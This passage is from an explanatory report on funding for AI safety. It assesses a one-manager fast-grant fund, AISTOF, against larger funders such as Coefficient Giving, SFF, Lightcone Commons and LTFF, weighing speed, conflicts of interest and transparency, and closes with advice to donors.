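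UK AISI has not published AISTOF's share, but its figures imply a rough upper limit. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money, so AISTOF and the other four newcomers together gave at most £6.4 million. Their total may be lower, because some of that £6.4 million may have come from earlier backers who increased their contributions. An equal split of the full amount would be about £1.3 million each, more than ten times AISTOF's average grant on Manifund, but there is no particular reason to expect an equal split.

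Zhang also sits on the advisory board of the trustworthy AI research programme at Schmidt Sciences, one of the original backers. It is not known whether this had anything to do with AISTOF joining the Alignment Project.

The project chooses its grants very differently from how Zhang does. Its first round was an open call that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, under 7.5% of all applications. This process can get money from AISTOF's donors to researchers whom neither Zhang nor Zhang's contacts have met.

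The winners include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. UK AISI does not match individual backers to projects, so AISTOF's money may have gone to any of the 60.

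## The case for fast grants as AI safety money grows

A little over a year after AISTOF opened, Good Ventures still supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The foundation gives away Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune on Open Philanthropy's advice. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, an article on the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Todd (2025) listed areas that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, the "rationality community" around the website LessWrong, outreach to high-school students, and work on whether AI systems might be sentient. Many think tanks outside the US also did not take the foundation's money, to avoid looking influenced by an American funder.

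Todd had just helped recommend grants in an SFF round. He guessed that groups in these areas could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. If so, a donor could do considerably more good per dollar by funding the best projects just below the bar than by adding to Open Philanthropy's giving.

Todd also said that Open Philanthropy, being large and short of staff, could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors", who find promising groups early and pass them on to Open Philanthropy for further funding. AISTOF fits that description well, though Todd did not mention it. He expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years.

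### Is money still scarce?

Much more money has arrived since then. The table gives the estimates for AI safety giving that Manifund had compiled by 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
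| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | not given | $100 million | 12 |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint funding | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| AISTOF | about $15 million | $40 million | 1 |

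Some of these figures are uncertain. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants. With five smaller funders added, the 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, some of it counted twice. AISTOF would supply about 2% of that and Coefficient Giving more than half. Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of SFF's main 2026 round, so the field still depends heavily on his money.

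Funding from the largest donors has grown very fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Nobody knows how much more will follow. The writer Nan Ransohoff has estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving for all causes. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, would not rely on those numbers, given rich donors' record on earlier promises. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that wealthy people have typically given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, while Ransohoff assumed closer to 10%. At the old rates, the forecast would shrink to roughly $4 billion to $15 billion. The same speaker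 thought the forecast could also be far too low.

Several grantmakers now say they are short of people rather than money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. Neither source is neutral, since Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

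In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a good objection. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, and that SFF's temporary evaluators moved millions to groups like these after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this was easy, and that if it was hard, SFF was probably doing harm and should stop.

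Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might lack money because Coefficient Giving had no time to reassess it or had not yet reached it in the queue. Both problems result from having too few staff. But he also said that some additional spending fell below Coefficient Giving's bar, and that some groups wanted a second funder but found less money available elsewhere. His team planned to spend much of its new capacity finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

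Small projects can still be short of money. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, according to Manifund. Its reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among those, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and at the average grant of about $30,000, another $1.8 million would have paid for them. So staff time seems to be the tighter limit for a funder with a billion dollars, but a beginner looking for $30,000 may win reviewers' support and still go unfunded for lack of money.

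### Why a few weeks can matter

On Manifund, AISTOF promises speed but doesn't explain why it matters. EA Funds, which manages several charitable funds, makes the fullest argument for fast grants in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It wrote that some projects may never happen if the money comes too late. Applicants who can't wait take a safer job or start a PhD. Whether a pilot runs often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders do not make grants that small.

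The two secondments that Zhang supported needed fast funding, because a temporary government post will not stay open until a funder's next grant round.

A fast grant can also keep a project going until a larger funder decides. There is no public evidence of how often AISTOF's grants do this, but a rough formula shows when it is worth trying:

*cost of one project saved = size of the grant ÷ (chance of closing during the wait × chance that the larger funder says yes)*

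Suppose a group needs $25,000 to survive for three months. It has a 30% chance of closing without the money, and a large funder has a 40% chance of backing it if it survives. Each project saved then costs about $208,000 on average. If the large funder has only a 10% chance of backing the group, the cost rises to $833,000. Bridging grants therefore work best when the grantmaker knows what large funders like, which favors someone as well connected as Zhang.

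The last argument for fast grants is that one informed person can decide in days what a committee decides in months. Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so an unknown applicant should not expect the same treatment. Coefficient Giving still allows up to three months for applications to its open programme for training and events.

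Small grants have become faster too. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, offers up to $20,000 through a 15-minute form and decides in five days on average. Manifund counted 1,181 of these grants by November 2026. They averaged just under $3,000, about the size of the visa grant Zhang made in 2024. BlueDot also covers travel, so a researcher in a similar position could now apply there.

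This weakens the case for AISTOF in small grants, where it once had less competition. AISTOF may have a clearer advantage with grants of around $100,000, its average on Manifund. BlueDot takes about four weeks to decide on grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new organisations. The Falcon Fund, which the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch runs on Manifund, aims to decide within about a week on grants of $25,000 to $150,000, but it started with only $500,000, and AISTOF has much more to give. However, AISTOF has not published its decision times, so the evidence for its speed comes only from its own description and Manifund's recommendation.

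### What could go wrong

Applicants may need certainty about timing more than speed, as JJ Hepburn argued in *Uncommon career advice*. Hepburn had stopped running an AI safety organisation partly because of the strain of waiting for funders, and would rather get an answer on day 85 when promised one within 90 days than on day 35 when promised one within 30. Publishing an average response time does not help, because an applicant who has waited longer than average still can't tell whether the answer is late. Hepburn proposed fixed rounds with deadlines that a funder could easily meet.

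A grantmaker replied in the comments that many of the most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. The grantmaker added that some applications took much longer to check than others, so reviewing them in rounds would delay the easy ones and force grantmakers to reject some hard ones. Hepburn agreed that people sometimes needed money quickly but thought separate funds should serve them.

AISTOF could be one of those funds. It has no application form, so it has no formal queue, but people who have approached Zhang may still be waiting without knowing for how long. Zhang could solve most of this problem by giving them a decision date in their first conversation.

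Reaching people outside Zhang's network is harder. EA Funds, which takes applications from anyone, expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to ask for. But open applications take time. If Zhang spent one hour on each of 581 applications, the reading alone would fill more than 14 forty-hour weeks. Reading applications that others have already collected would take less time. Manifund's are public, and Lightcone Commons shares its pool with participating funders.

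AISTOF also depends on one person's judgement. If the fund gives away $40 million this year, it will give about three times as much per staff member as Coefficient Giving. Some of the money may go to pools where other people choose the grants, as with the Alignment Project, but Zhang would still have little time to check each remaining grant.

Adding reviewers does not prevent every mistake. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation after learning that the recipient had made public statements it found objectionable. SFF had already paid that person a speculation grant, so it was too late to hold back the fast money, but its slower process had also approved a grant to them.

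Conflicts of interest are likely in such a small field. Zhang's roles at Schmidt Sciences, SFF and several charities bring useful information, and nothing in the public record shows that they have distorted a grant. But AISTOF's description does not mention a rule for applicants with ties to Zhang. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made small grants since 2017, moved money to a platform run by one of its own managers, and the platform waived its fees. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) answered that a bigger problem than fees was that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable if everyone recognised it. If AISTOF required a second person to approve grants to applicants with ties to Zhang, those grants would take a day or two longer.

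Donors cannot easily check the results either, because AISTOF does not publish a full list of its grants or the reasons for most of them. Some grants have to stay private, for instance when publicity would harm the recipient's work. But EA Funds plans to leave such grants out of its public database while still counting them in its totals, and AISTOF could do the same. That plan was still untested as of November 2026. EA Funds had not yet published a grant or a report from its new fund, although the first report was not due until the end of the year.

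Finally, some work needs years of steady support, which a fund built for quick decisions may be poorly suited to provide. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. An organisation with that commitment can hire senior people, while one with six months' money has trouble offering anyone a secure job. Hepburn described losing a renewal as being "fired by someone I have never met", and advised funders to fund a project fully or reject it.

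The usual answer is that a fast fund makes the first grant and a large funder then takes over. That works if the large funder is likely to approve a grant. Otherwise, the fast grant may only postpone the closure, and the founder loses another six months.

### Rounds, public proposals and open applications

Other funders have tried to combine speed with more scrutiny. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a platform on which evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. Like SFF's S-process, it combines many judgements, but any donor can bring money or an evaluator. When several funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. The first funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the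 second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total. Fees normally add 5%.

Applications for the first round closed in August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. Habryka had planned a round every three months but now aims for one a month. For urgent cases, a funder can give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately. If the next round backs the same project, its money first goes to repaying the grantor. In the earlier example, a 40% chance of repayment would cut the expected cost of the $25,000 grant to $15,000, and the cost per saved project from $208,000 to $125,000. AISTOF has not announced a similar arrangement with any larger funder.

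Manifund publishes proposals that anyone can fund. It also lets "regrantors" spend other people's money on their own judgement, sometimes within days. Donors can read the proposal and the discussion before giving, which they cannot do at AISTOF, but people with sensitive plans may not want to post them. About 167 projects received $7 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

LTFF let anyone apply without an introduction, and part-time managers who worked in the field judged the applications. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Many people complained that its answers were slow and unpredictable, and Hepburn knew of people who had won funding but found the process so unpleasant that they never applied again. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long Term Future Fund grant round*, the fund said it would return to a fixed deadline. People who applied by 15 February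 would hear by 31 March, and urgent cases could use a faster route with a higher bar. This was close to what Hepburn had asked for, but the public database shows only 20 grants for 2025.

The managers closed LTFF in August 2026. One of them explained in the closing announcement that they had other valuable work, and that some grants to individuals, companies and policy projects created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. The same manager doubted that a lack of time to evaluate grants was the main obstacle to spending billions well. The manager thought the ability to notice overlooked ideas and act on them mattered more, and that full-time grantmaking gave people little chance to develop it. If that is right, Zhang's full-time role has a drawback, because someone who mostly makes grants has less contact with research and building organisations.

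The Transformative AI Fund has replaced LTFF, with one full-time grantmaker and about $1 million to start. Someone choosing where to apply in November 2026 faced these waits:

| Funder | Who decides | How to be considered | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISTOF | Zhang | contact with Zhang, or a proposal on Manifund | not published |
| Lightcone Commons | funders, often following evaluators | open application | about two months in the first round |
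| Manifund | individual donors and regrantors | public proposal | days at best, no guarantee |
| Transformative AI Fund | its staff | open application | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |
| BlueDot's grants up to $20,000 | its staff | open application | 5 days on average |

### Choosing where to give

A newly rich donor often gives to the first credible organisation with a good pitch, as Fortune (2026) observed. Before giving, a donor can quickly compare a fast fund, an adviser and direct gifts, because each requires a different kind of trust.

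Donors to AISTOF trust Zhang to find good projects, check them and be honest about mistakes, with little public evidence to go on. In return, they do almost no work and can help projects that might close before a slower funder replies. The fund suits donors who know Zhang or can speak to people who do.

An adviser leaves the final decision with the donor, but the donor has to trust the adviser's staff and priorities. Manifund reports that Longview looks to advise people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving more than $100,000. Coefficient Giving advises donors who give more than $250,000 a year. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice gives a charity a second source of money, but the choice still relies on Coefficient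 Giving's judgment, so it does little about the blind spots that Todd described.

People who give directly rely on their own judgement. They can support political campaigns, which charitable foundations cannot. EA Funds, which was raising money for its own fund at the time, warned that direct donors tend to find organisations with good publicity, which need the money least. It conceded that a well-connected donor might do better alone. Todd advised donors to contact organisations for more information and ask around for criticism of them. Habryka suggests about 50 hours for a donor who picks projects on Lightcone Commons personally, 10 for one who has to find a trusted evaluator, and as little as two or three for one who already has an evaluator.

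Before giving to any fast fund, a donor should ask for a complete list of its grants, including those that failed, in confidence if necessary. The donor can then pick a few and ask the recipients when they first spoke to the manager, when the money arrived and what they would have done without it. For AISTOF, a donor could use the answers to check how fast the fund was and how much difference its money made.

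The donor should also ask who approves a grant when the manager knows the recipient, and how much money the fund has not yet committed. If that balance is large, another donation may go unspent for months. Zhang has advised charities to keep spare cash in a government money market fund, so the donor can reasonably ask whether AISTOF does the same.

A fund with one manager also needs a plan for that person's departure. LTFF's managers closed their fund partly because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people. They spent most of the remaining $3.7 million on existing applicants and similar projects. AISTOF's donors should know in advance whether they would get their money back, choose a new manager or leave the decision to the charity that holds the money.
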